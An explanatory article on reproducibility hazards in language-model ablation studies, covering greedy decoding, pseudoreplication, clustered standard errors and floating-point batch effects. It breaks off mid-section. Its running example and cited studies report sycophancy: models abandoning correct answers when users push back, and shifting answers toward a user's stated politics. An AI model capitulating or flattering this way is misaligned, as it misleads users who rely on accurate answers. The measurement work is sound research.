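# Reproducibility hazards in language-model ablation experiments: deterministic decoding, hook installation and memory exhaustion

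## Ablation experiments and what a repeated run is meant to show

An ablation experiment disables one part of a language model while the model runs and compares the output with that of the intact model. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside trained networks, use these experiments to find which parts a behaviour depends on. If disabling a component makes the behaviour disappear, that is some evidence that the component contributed to it. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, express the effect as Δ = P(ablated model) − P(full model), where P is a chosen measure of performance.

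Most studies measure more than one such difference. A typical study tests many settings, or conditions, on the same prompts in a single long run (a sweep), and may repeat each condition several times. Three ordinary features of these runs can make the results look stronger or more complete than they are: the rule for choosing each output token, the code that performs the ablation, and the limited memory of the graphics processor (GPU) running the model.

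### From a prompt to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes how a transformer, the standard design for such models, processes them. The model looks up a vector of d numbers, called an embedding, for each token in the prompt and encodes the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in some models and 96 or more in others.

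Each layer has an attention part, which combines information from different positions in the text, and a feedforward network, which works on each position separately. Each part computes an output from the vector it receives and adds that output to the vector, so the vector at any depth equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Activations are all the model's intermediate values, including the residual stream.

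The attention part has several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head uses matrix multiplication to compute a query, a key and a value vector for each position. It then takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key of every position up to and including the current one, divides by the square root of the number of entries in the key, and applies a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one. The head uses these weights to average the value vectors, and a last matrix, W_O, maps the average back into the residual stream. This moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied model, has 144 heads, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024.

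Elhage and colleagues show that multiplying the stacked outputs of all the heads by W_O gives the same result as multiplying each head's output by its own block of W_O and adding the products. Removing a head is therefore exactly equivalent to dropping one term from the sum. In code, the intervention has to act on the head's output before W_O, because each output channel of W_O can receive contributions from all the heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) covers this point at length.

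After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an unembedding matrix. The product has one entry for every token in the vocabulary. These entries are the logits, the raw scores for the next token, and a softmax converts them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(u_i) / Σ_j exp(u_j)

where u_i is the logit of token i. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next.

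The decoding rule determines how the next token is chosen. Suppose the only candidates are "Mars", "Venus" and "Jupiter", with logits 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Greedy decoding takes the highest-scoring token at every step, so it always returns "Mars" for these logits. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it returns "Mars" about two times in three. Two common variants of sampling limit which tokens can be drawn. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. With k = 2, "Jupiter" drops out, and the probabilities of "Mars" and "Venus" rise to 0.73 and 0.27. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Many programs also have a temperature setting, which divides the logits before the softmax. Low temperatures concentrate probability on the most likely token, and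 "temperature 0" conventionally means greedy decoding.

### Four kinds of ablation

Every ablation replaces a component's activation with another value, and the kinds of ablation differ in which value they use. Zero ablation uses 0. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over many prompts; Li and Janson averaged over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position. Resample ablation uses the component's activation on another, randomly chosen prompt, so the value is realistic but comes from the wrong text.

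The choice of replacement value makes a large difference to the measured damage. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, disabled a random half of the individual attention activations in Mistral 7B, which predicts the next token correctly 60% of the time without ablation. Accuracy fell to 50% with mean ablation and 48% with zero ablation. It fell to between 18% and 27% with three versions of resampling, which took their values from random characters, random tokens or generated text. The gap depends on the model, and in an image classifier of similar design, zero and mean ablation gave the same accuracy.

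Li and Janson's explanation is that ablation does two things. It deletes the component's information about the prompt, and it inserts a value that later layers may treat as information about some other prompt, or that is unlike anything from training. They call the second effect spoofing. To separate the two, they searched for the constant replacement value that does the least harm. Neither this constant nor zero carries information about the prompt, so any extra harm from zero must come from spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small, using a task that involves completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, the best constant did 11% of the harm that zero did, 33% of the harm from the mean and 18% of the harm from resampling. Most of the harm measured by zero ablation on that task therefore came from spoofing. Huang uses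 only zero ablation and accepts that the same caveat applies to those experiments.

Directional ablation is more selective. It leaves the component running and removes only what lies along one direction of the activation. For an activation x and a vector d of length 1,

x' = x − (x·d)d

In two dimensions, with d = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), the dot product x·d is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2d = (1.2, 1.6) leaves x' = (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with d is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. If x is moved one unit along d, to (2.6, 1.8), the dot product is 3, the formula subtracts (1.8, 2.4), and the result is again (0.8, −0.6). Two activations that differed only along d are now the same, so later computation cannot depend on that difference. The length of d matters because (3, 4) points the same way as (0.6, 0.8), but using it as d would subtract (30, 40) from the original x.

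In a real model x has thousands of entries, and experimenters usually estimate d from data. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, took the difference, for each question, between the average activation when the model gave up a correct answer and the average when it kept it. They then projected that direction out at every layer. Removing it at only one layer would not be enough, because later layers can write the component back into the residual stream. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives this reason for a similar design, which fits a direction at layer 40 and removes it at all 80 layers.

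### The running example

The behaviour that Aamir and Bin Adil studied is a convenient example. A model answers a trivia question correctly, the user replies with something like "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model answers again. Their earlier paper, *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), reports that two models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 42% and 43% of such exchanges.

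Imagine a team that wants to know which parts of an 8-billion-parameter model produce this. It has 200 questions, all of which the model answered correctly in a screening pass. That restriction is there because, as Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, point out, a bare count of changed answers adds together corrections and capitulations. Each prompt contains the question, the model's correct answer and one scripted objection, and each generation is the reply to that objection. Every condition therefore starts from the same correct answer. (Aamir and Bin Adil let the ablated model produce the first answer too, and kept only the questions that it got right both with and without the ablation.)

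The team has a baseline and five ablations:

| Condition | What happens inside the model |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing changes |
| Chosen heads, zero | Ten selected attention heads output 0 |
| Chosen heads, mean | The same ten heads output their average |
| Random heads, zero | Ten heads drawn at random output 0 |
| Fitted direction | Projection removes a direction estimated from other questions, at every layer |
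| Random direction | Projection removes a random direction, at every layer |

Attention heads are a reasonable target. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, found the most predictive signal for this behaviour in a small set of heads in the middle layers. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) presents evidence that an unspecific objection brings in heads that suppress the original correct answer. The random conditions are included because almost any interference changes the text. When *From Behavior to Mechanism* removed a random direction, 42 of 50 completions were worded differently, but the behaviour under study remained.

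For each reply, a grader judges which answer the model settles on and records whether it has abandoned the correct one. A search for the correct word would fail on "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus", and Aamir and Bin Adil found that such string matching missed 18 to 24 percentage points of capitulation. A model can also withdraw its answer without offering another. The running example counts both this and a switch to a wrong answer as abandonment, so that each reply has a yes-or-no outcome. It also keeps the detailed verdict, because the results can depend on which cases are counted. In their later paper, Aamir and Bin Adil divided the number of questions where only an emotional appeal moved Qwen2.5-1.5B by the number where only plain doubt did. The ratio was 0.41 when they counted only switches and 1.47 when they also counted withdrawals, although the second figure was not statistically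 significant.

The team runs every condition five times. With 200 questions and six conditions that makes 200 × 6 × 5 = 6,000 planned generations.

### Three reasons to run it again

Researchers repeat an experiment for at least three different purposes, and a rerun that serves one may be useless for the others.

The most modest purpose of a repeated run is to check that the code gives the same answer twice. Huang reran three complete experiments, and the saved result files matched byte for byte, apart from the timestamp. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026), a paper on model leaderboards, allows a check on a smaller part of the process. Readers can regenerate all its numbers from released records and one random seed in about ten seconds, without a GPU. Such checks are useful even when the seed is fixed. Aamir and Bin Adil fixed theirs but found that one step of their analysis went through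 the questions in a different order each time the program started, which shifted their statistical thresholds by up to 0.02. However, agreement between two runs shows only that the procedure is stable, not that it measures the right thing.

Random variation can be estimated only if something in the experiment is free to vary, such as the sampled tokens, the choice of heads for a control, or the choice of questions. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) compares each targeted ablation with the average over ten random sets of the same number of components. Huang zeroed the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time. Over five selected heads, the log-probability of the correct word fell by an average of 0.412 per head, and a fall of that size cuts the probability to about two thirds. To measure how much this result depends on the test examples, Huang redrew them with replacement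 2,000 times (the bootstrap), which gave a 95% interval of 0.353 to 0.474. To estimate the average effect of arbitrarily chosen heads, Huang drew five heads at random 1,000 times and averaged their single-head effects in the same way. Most of these averages lay between −0.033 and 0.113.

It also matters whether a finding holds on new prompts or on another model. Huang chose the five heads using one half of the examples and found that their effect held up on the other half. A further claim, that the heads mattered more for the copying task under study than for arithmetic, had weak support in the first experiment (p = 0.078) and less in a larger one (p = 0.274). Aamir and Bin Adil tested their ablation on a second model family. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the direction cut the rate of switching to a wrong answer by 4.8 percentage points, with an interval from 1.2 to 8.3. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rate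 rose by 1.4 points, with an interval that included zero. An effect as large as the one in Qwen would be a net change of about ten of the 200 questions in the running example.

The two papers by Aamir and Bin Adil also contain the clearest case of a result that would repeat with the same prompts but did not hold when they were reworded. In the earlier paper, Llama-3.2-1B gave way far more readily to an emotional appeal than to plain doubt, with a ratio of 4.0, the largest effect in the study. Each type of objection was a single fixed sentence, and rerunning the experiment with the same sentences would have given 4.0 again. The later paper used five wordings of each type, and the ratio was 0.86, statistically indistinguishable from no difference. Aamir and Bin Adil concluded that the original result depended on the particular sentences used.

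The repeats in the running example use the same questions, wording and model, so they can check the code but can't show whether the result holds for other questions or models. They can measure random variation only if something differs between repeats, and greedy decoding on fixed prompts is meant to prevent such differences.

At each new token in this run, the inference engine (the software that executes the model) decodes by choosing the token with the highest logit. The ablations depend on hooks, which are functions that the team attaches to parts of the model to replace activations as it runs. TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, the guide to a library for such experiments, shows a hook that zeroes an attention head in two lines of code. Memory limits the run until all 6,000 generations are saved, because the GPU has to hold the model's weights and the working data for every generation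 in progress.

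## Why repeated greedy runs are identical, and how many observations they supply

Greedy decoding has no random step. On each run the inference engine receives the same token numbers, applies the same weights in the same order and computes bit-identical logits, so the same token has the highest logit. The engine appends that token, so the next step also starts from an identical input, and so does every later step until the reply ends. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) lists what has to stay fixed: the weights, the prompt, the decoding settings and the numerical environment, which includes the hardware, the software version and the batch layout (how the engine groups prompts for processing). Changing any of these can alter the last digits of a logit and, when two tokens are nearly tied, change which one has the highest logit, as the next section explains.

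Repeated runs of an ablation are identical only if the hook is deterministic too. Zeroing ten heads, inserting stored averages and projecting out a stored direction all meet this requirement, because the new activation depends only on the old one and on fixed numbers. A hook that picks a random donor prompt each time it runs can change the output between runs, and so can one that updates a running average, because its effect on a prompt depends on which prompts came earlier.

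### The inert seed, and the random steps that remain

Programs generate "random" numbers from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. A sampling decoder uses these numbers to choose tokens, but a greedy decoder does not, so running a condition with seeds 1 to 5 produces five copies of the same replies. Matching scores across the five seeds are therefore not evidence of stability.

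*There Is No Neutral Harness* documents this unusually well. The paper scores 12 models on 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 versions of the test set-up, and it lists every step that uses random numbers:

| Step | What the random numbers decide |
|---|---|
| Item sampling | Which questions the models answer |
| Option orderings | Five shuffled orders of the answer options |
| Generation | Nothing, because the temperature is 0 |
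| Bootstrap of score gaps | The intervals for gaps between neighbouring models |
| Bootstrap of a correlation | The width of its interval, not the estimate |
| Tie-break | Which 64 questions complete a 100-question subset |
| Random subsets | The comparison figure for that subset |

The code sets a generation seed anyway, so that anyone who later raises the temperature inherits a seeded run.

The seed changed an answer only in the tie-break. The analysis needed the 100 questions that best separate strong models from weak ones. Thirty-six were clearly above the cutoff and 102 were exactly on it, so the other 64 were drawn at random from those tied. The number of models that could finish first under at least one set-up ranged from four to seven, depending on the draw. An earlier version filled the 64 places by file order and produced a count that its author could not reproduce. The final paper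 gives the spread over 200 draws.

An ablation sweep also involves random draws. The team in the running example randomly drew 200 questions from a larger pool, ten heads for one control, and a direction for another. Resample ablation would also need randomly drawn donor prompts, and any bootstrap draws random numbers after the model has finished running. The records should include the seed for each of these draws because it can affect the results.

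Repeats therefore add information if the team draws a new random control direction for each one, because the five results then show how much the damage depends on the direction. If the team reuses one direction, the repeats are identical. With every condition fixed in advance, the 6,000 planned generations contain only 1,200 different ones.

### What repeats do to the variance

Score each reply 1 if the model abandons its answer and 0 if it does not. Two things make the average score uncertain. Some questions are easier to talk the model out of than others, so a different set of questions would give a different average. And if the decoder samples, the same question can come out differently the next time. For n prompts with R independent repeats each, the variance of the mean is

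Var(mean) = s_between²/n + s_within²/(nR)

Here s_between² is the variance, across questions, of each question's long-run rate, and s_within² is the variance of single replies around that rate, averaged over questions. Miller (2024) derives this result in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, using K for the number of repeats. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the two sources of variance data noise and prediction noise, respectively.

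R, the number of repeats, appears only in the second term of the variance. Under greedy decoding s_within is zero, so that term vanishes and the variance is s_between²/n however many repeats are run.

Suppose the model abandons its answer on 40 of the 200 questions in the baseline and on 30 when the team removes the fitted direction. It abandons its answer in both conditions on 18 questions and in neither on 148. The other 34 questions are discordant, as the model abandons its answer only in the baseline on 22 and only under ablation on 12. The change in the abandonment rate is (12 − 22)/200, or −5 percentage points.

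The standard error is the typical size of the error that comes from sampling these particular questions. Each question has a difference of −1, 0 or +1, and the variance of the 200 differences is 0.168, so the standard error is √(0.168/200) = 0.029, or 2.9 points. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors and runs from −10.7 to +0.7 points. It includes zero, so the result is suggestive at best.

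Suppose someone loads all five repeats into the analysis as 1,000 questions. The change is still −5 points, but the discordant rows now number 110 in one direction and 60 in the other. The standard error falls to 1.3 points, and the interval runs from −7.5 to −2.5. An exact test computes the probability that a fair coin would split the discordant rows at least this unevenly. It gives p = 0.12 for a single run and about 0.0002 for all five. Correcting for the five ablations in the sweep would not fix the mistake, because 0.0002 is still well below the stricter threshold of 0.01.

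### Pseudoreplication

Biologists call this error pseudoreplication. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, defined it as testing for a treatment effect when the treatments are not replicated, though samples may be, or when the replicates are not statistically independent. In a typical case, an experimenter fertilises one field, leaves another alone, and measures fifty plants in each. The measurements describe each field, but there is only one field per treatment, and the two may have differed from the start. Hurlbert found the error in 27% of 176 experimental studies, and in 48% of those that used inferential statistics.

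Pseudoreplication occurs in neuroscience as well as ecology. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, Lazic (2010) examined one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, found pseudoreplication in 12% of the papers and suspected it in another 36%, which gave too little information to tell. *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?* distinguishes genuine replication, which increases the sample size N, from pseudoreplication, which does not.

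What counts as N depends on the claim, and biologists disagree about some cases. For an experiment that applies two treatments twice each to the same mouse, Lazic and colleagues counted the four measurements as independent. *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication* objects that the measurements share the mouse's genetics, age and environment, so treating them as independent can raise the false positive rate if the claim is about more than that mouse. Schank, in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?*, argues that the whole concern about pseudoreplication comes from misunderstandings of randomisation, independence and hypothesis testing.

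In the ablation example, the unit also depends on the claim. If the team only wants to report what happened on these 200 questions, with this model and this code, it can say that 40 became 30 without an error bar. If the claim is about trivia questions in general, the unit is the question and n = 200. If it is about language models in general, the unit is the model and n = 1. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) treats the model as the unit. All six of its models showed the effect in the same direction, and an exact test gave p = 0.031, the lowest value possible with six models. The five greedy copies count as only one run under any of these claims, so Schank's objection, even if it holds for field plots and mice, does not justify counting them separately.

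Psychologists who use language models as stand-ins for human participants face a milder version of the problem of counting repeated runs as separate observations. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) accepts that repeated completions of one prompt may be independent draws from that model's output distribution, but warns that counting them as separate participants inflates the sample size and narrows interval estimates. The problem is worse with greedy decoding because the repeated outputs are copies rather than independent draws. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends planning sample size by the number of statistically independent units, such as distinct prompt conditions.

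### Pairing and clustering by question

The standard error of 2.9 points comes from comparing the two conditions question by question. An analyst with only the two totals, 40 and 30, would have to treat them as coming from separate sets of questions and would get 3.8 points. Pairing helps because a question that is hard to hold in one condition tends to be hard to hold in the other. In Miller's notation, the variance of the difference is (Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B))/n, so any positive covariance reduces it, which Miller calls a "free" gain. The exact test on discordant questions, McNemar's test, is the paired version for yes-or-no outcomes.

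The remedy for related rows is to treat each group of them as a cluster. With d for the difference in one row, d̄ for the overall mean and N for the number of rows, the clustered standard error is

SE = (1/N) × √( Σ over clusters of (Σ over rows in the cluster of (d − d̄))² )

This gives 2.9 points again when applied to the 1,000 rows above, with each question and its copies as one cluster. Every cluster sum is five times as large, and so is N, so the factors of five cancel. An analysis that clusters by question is therefore safe even if someone forgets to remove the copies.

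Real data fall between full duplication and independence. Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three public tests. On DROP, where many questions share a passage of text, the clustered error was 1.34 against a naive 0.44, about three times as large. On MGSM, which asks each question in several languages, the ratio was 1.88, and on RACE-H only 1.10. (*evalci* (2026), a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons, quotes the threefold figure as if it came from repeated answers to one item. It came from different questions about the same passage.)

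A bootstrap also works if it resamples whole questions, each with all its rows, and takes the middle 95% of the recomputed effects as the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples this way because its paraphrases of one question are not independent. It also cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

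A sweep with six conditions also involves more than one comparison. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's method to any number of models or ablations by fitting a single statistical model with a separate effect for each condition and a random effect for each question or cluster of questions. With two conditions and no clusters, this reduces to the paired calculation above.

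### The capitulation study

Aamir and Bin Adil's later paper shows how to vary the prompts instead of repeating greedy runs. They tested eight models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the same 568 trivia questions, using greedy decoding and no repeats. After the first answer, the user expresses doubt, cites an authority, expresses disappointment, or reports what other people think. Each of these four types of pushback has five wordings. A fixed calculation on the question's identifier and the type selects one, so a given question and type get the same wording with every model and on every rerun.

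The ablation used only questions that had not been used to estimate the direction. The outcome is how often the model switched to a wrong answer, and the intervals come from 2,000 bootstrap draws of whole questions.

| Model | Questions | Change in switching rate (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 97 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 150 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 177 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |

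The smallest model is a negative control because its direction had already failed a validation test. The Llama result also calls for caution because 13% of the replies in both arms fell into repetition loops, a fault of generation with hooks.

The Qwen2.5-7B effect is about as large as the one in the running example, yet its interval excludes zero with only 150 questions. Part of the reason may be that each question contributes several exchanges with different kinds of pushback. These exchanges are related, which the bootstrap allows for, but their prompts differ, so they add some new information, whereas a fifth greedy run of the same prompt adds none.

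Varying the wording changed the Llama-3.2-1B result most, lowering the ratio from 4.0 to 0.86. The lower ratio is the 30 questions on which only the emotional appeal caused a switch divided by the 35 on which only plain doubt did. Also counting withdrawn answers changed these totals to 45 and 44. In terms of the variance formula, wording was another source of variation, which the earlier study had sampled once.

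Five wordings are still few, and their results differed widely. Models withdrew their answers in 0.9% of exchanges with the original sentences, but in 25 to 30% with three of the four new sets. Those three sets had dropped the explicit request to reconsider, and the models often responded to the framing instead, for example by replying that they had no friends when told that their friends disagreed. Any study that counts withdrawals as abandonment, as the running example does, could wrongly include such replies.

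The bootstrap doesn't fully cover this either, because it resamples only questions, and many questions share each wording (roughly 20 to 35 of those in the table, for each type of pushback). *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) links this sort of problem to the "fixed-effect fallacy" in psychology, in which an analysis treats a sample of stimuli as the whole set. The intervals in the table are best read as applying only to these wordings.

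One of Aamir and Bin Adil's arguments for paired tests also needs a correction. In Qwen2.5-14B, emotional appeals and plain doubt had nearly the same overall rates, 19.5% and 18.8%, but the paired test found 10 discordant questions in one direction and 33 in the other. They conclude that the overall rates mislead. Pairing alone can't explain the contrast, because on a single set of questions the difference between two rates always equals the difference between the discordant counts divided by the number of questions, here 23/339, or 6.8 points. The overall rates must cover different replies from the paired test or use a different definition of failure.

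### Greedy or sampled decoding

If greedy repeats add nothing, a team might sample its replies instead. Researchers disagree about whether it should, partly because they disagree about what a greedy reply represents.

The greedy reply is not necessarily the model's most likely reply. Suppose the first token is "Yes" with probability 0.6 or "No" with probability 0.4, and the most likely continuations have probability 0.5 after "Yes" and 0.9 after "No". Greedy decoding picks "Yes" and produces a reply with probability 0.30, while the most likely reply starting with "No" has probability 0.36. The lecture notes *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) describe this as the main defect of greedy search, which selects each token without accounting for later ones. Users of a sampling system would also rarely see the greedy reply. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large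 Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the top token has probability 0.45 at every step. Sampling then reproduces ten greedy tokens in a row with probability 0.45¹⁰, or about one time in 2,900.

Greedy decoding also hides the size of an ablation's effect, which is the more serious loss. If one token decides whether the model gives way, an ablation that cuts the probability of giving way from 45% to 5% leaves the greedy reply unchanged, so the measured effect is zero. A cut from 51% to 49% reverses the reply and is measured as a complete change. These errors may partly cancel when averaged over many questions, but this is not guaranteed.

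Miller works through what this rounding does to the variance. Let the chance of a score of 1 vary evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. With sampling, s_between² is 1/12 and s_within² is 1/6. With greedy decoding every chance becomes 0 or 1, so s_within² is zero but s_between² rises to 1/4. The formula then gives these standard errors for the average score, in percentage points:

| Design | Generations | Greedy | Sampled |
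|---|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, once | 200 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 200 questions, five times | 1,000 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 questions, once | 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

In this example, greedy decoding moves all the sampling noise into the differences between questions, where repeated runs cannot reduce it. It can also bias the result. If the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 1/3 to 1 across questions, the average score is 2/3 with sampling and 3/4 with greedy decoding. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variance, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. When the answer is a single token, recording that token's probability is better because it removes the sampling noise without rounding the probability to 0 or 1.

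In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) make a broader case against deterministic evaluation. They argue that a model defines a distribution over replies, and that a single greedy reply hides rare failures, including dangerous ones that appear only after many samples. They prefer a distribution of outputs that stays stable from run to run over outputs that match bit for bit. But they accept that exact repetition is very useful for debugging, regression testing and some scientific audits, and an ablation experiment has much in common with debugging.

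Some measures avoid much of the dispute. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3 8B for features that push its output towards Hindi or Spanish. They compared the total probability of target-language tokens with that of English tokens over the first three steps, a measure that detects small shifts even when the greedy token stays the same.

Greedy decoding is good for showing that an intervention changed the computation, because any difference between the arms must come from the intervention. It is a poor way to estimate how often a behaviour occurs in use, which is the question in the running example.

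Some studies have used both sampling and greedy decoding, so their results can show how much the choice matters in practice. Törnberg and Schimmel asked six models 500 political survey questions, either with no introduction or with the user claiming to be a progressive Democrat or a conservative Republican. They measured each answer's distance from Democratic respondents' answers on a normalised scale. They ran every combination four times at temperature 1.0 and once with greedy decoding.

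Repeated samples of the same combination had an average standard deviation of 0.021 and a median of zero, so in most cases the model chose the same option all four times. In the main result, models moved much further for the conservative user than for the progressive one, and the 27,000 additional sampled calls changed this asymmetry little. Averaged over the six models, it was 0.150 with four samples and 0.161 with greedy decoding. The two methods differed most for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 0.101 with four samples and 0.135 with greedy decoding.

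*Repetition, Not Length* (2026) found similar agreement in a speech synthesiser that loses count on repetitive texts. The synthesiser's success rate was 75.0 points lower on repetitive texts than on control texts with sampling, and 72.2 points lower with greedy decoding. The paper correctly counts 216 sampled generations from three seeds and 72 greedy generations from one seed, treating that single seed as the whole greedy arm.

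Both comparisons involve large effects, and the survey answers were single letters. The agreement may not carry over to free-form replies of 150 tokens, where sampling has far more chances to diverge, or to ablation effects, which in this field are often only a few points. Running one sampled arm alongside the greedy one would show whether the agreement holds in a given study.

Even with sampling, new questions usually give more precision than repeats. For a fixed number of generations nR, the second term of the variance formula stays the same however the team divides them between questions and repeats, and the first term is smallest when every generation uses a different question. Repeats help when questions are scarce or expensive, but their value declines quickly. In Miller's example, two samples per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of samples can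 cut it by more than two thirds.

Repeated samples are more useful for estimating the difference between an ablated and an intact model. In that case, s_between measures how much the ablation's effect varies across questions, which may be small even when the questions differ greatly in difficulty. If the ablation lowered the chance of giving way by exactly the same amount on every question, s_between would be zero, and a new sample of an old question would be as informative as a new question.

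In the running example, 4,800 generations would reproduce text already on file. Using them instead to test 800 more questions in all six conditions would bring the standard error down to a valid figure of about 1.3 points, provided the new questions gave similar results to the old ones. The difficulty is finding enough usable questions, because Qwen2.5-7B answered only 345 of Aamir and Bin Adil's 568 questions correctly. At that rate, the team would have to screen about 1,650 questions to get 1,000 it could use.

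## How batch size, padding, precision and hardware change greedy output

Greedy decoding repeats identically only while the numerical environment stays the same, and in a long sweep it often changes. If the team in the running example processes its 200 questions in batches of 32, the last eight run in a smaller batch. The model performs the same mathematics on every question, but the GPU may add up the numbers for those eight in a different order. Because the GPU rounds intermediate results, a different order can change the reply.

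### Rounding and near-ties

Computers store most non-integer numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. From left to right, 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 = 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Longer sums have more possible results. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He and colleagues, takes eight numbers whose exact total is zero, adds them in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different answers.

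Language models usually run in one of two 16-bit formats, BF16 or FP16. BF16 keeps two to three significant digits and FP16 about three, while the 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven. For example, both 16-bit formats round 1.00012 to exactly 1 (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*).

A rounding error changes greedy output only if it changes which token has the highest logit. Yuan and colleagues give an example where the next word could be "know" or "have". In one set-up "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, and in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Even the wider gap in the first set-up could come from rounding, because those two probabilities imply logits 0.125 apart, which is exactly one rounding step in BF16 for numbers between 16 and 32.

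After such a flip, the model computes every later token from different text, so the two replies can diverge completely. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran TinyLlama-1.1B on 100 school maths problems in both BF16 and FP16, and the replies differed on 59 of them. Where they diverged, the median gap between the top two logits was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases it was exactly zero. In the replies that agreed, the median gap at comparable steps was about 5.9. The rounding error that had built up over the model's 22 layers did not distinguish steps that flipped from steps that didn't, so the flips depended on how close the top two logits already were.

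### Repeatable but dependent on the batch

A computation is run-to-run deterministic if the same inputs always give the same output. It is batch-invariant if the result for one prompt does not depend on how many other prompts the engine processes with it. Thinking Machines Lab shows that the first property does not imply the second. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times in BF16 gave bit-identical results every time. A second script multiplied a single row by a matrix, then multiplied 2,048 rows, including the first one, by the same matrix. The two results for the shared row differed by as much as 1,669, and the script gives the same discrepancy whenever it runs again on the same hardware and software. (The discrepancy is so large because the test adds thousands of products of up to a million in size, which mostly cancel.)

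Batch size can change greedy output because it affects how a GPU divides its work. Each operation runs as a small program called a kernel, which spreads the calculation over many cores. When the batch is large, each core can compute a whole sum alone. When the batch is small, there are fewer sums than cores, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and combine the partial totals, which changes the order of addition. This can affect normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, but not operations that treat every number separately.

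Normalisation rescales the vector at each position between parts of the model. The common method, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the square root of the mean of its squared entries, so the kernel adds up thousands of squares. One core handles each vector from start to finish when the batch contains many vectors, but the kernel may split a single vector into pieces when there are few.

In matrix multiplication, each entry of the output is a long sum of products. The kernel divides the output into tiles, typically 128 by 128 entries, and assigns each tile to a core. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 entries has only 64 tiles, too few to occupy the whole GPU, so the kernel may also split the sums inside each tile. For a very small batch, it may switch to a different hardware instruction, which adds in a different order. Most of these kernels treat every position in the batch alike, but an alternative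 design called stream-K splits the sums differently from tile to tile, so a prompt's result can also depend on its place in the batch.

Attention sums over all the earlier tokens as well as over the entries of each vector. The kernel processes the tokens in blocks, and the way the engine handles the text can change where the blocks fall. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab with blocks of 32 tokens, 128 tokens processed together fill four blocks. If the keys and values of 80 tokens are already stored in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them, and the engine handles those tokens separately from the 48 new ones, it needs three blocks for the old tokens and two for the new, so it combines five partial sums instead of four. During generation, each reply adds only one token at a time, which leaves little work to divide between cores, so the kernel often splits the sum over earlier tokens too.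 The number of pieces can depend on how much other work is in the batch.

### The dispute over the cause

Yuan and colleagues attribute variation in output to parallel threads, whose order can change from one execution to the next and alter the result of a sum. Thinking Machines Lab calls this the "concurrency + floating point" hypothesis and quotes their paper as an example. The hypothesis is true of some kernels, such as those that use an atomic add. This operation lets many cores add to one total in whatever order they finish, so two identical runs can give different totals.

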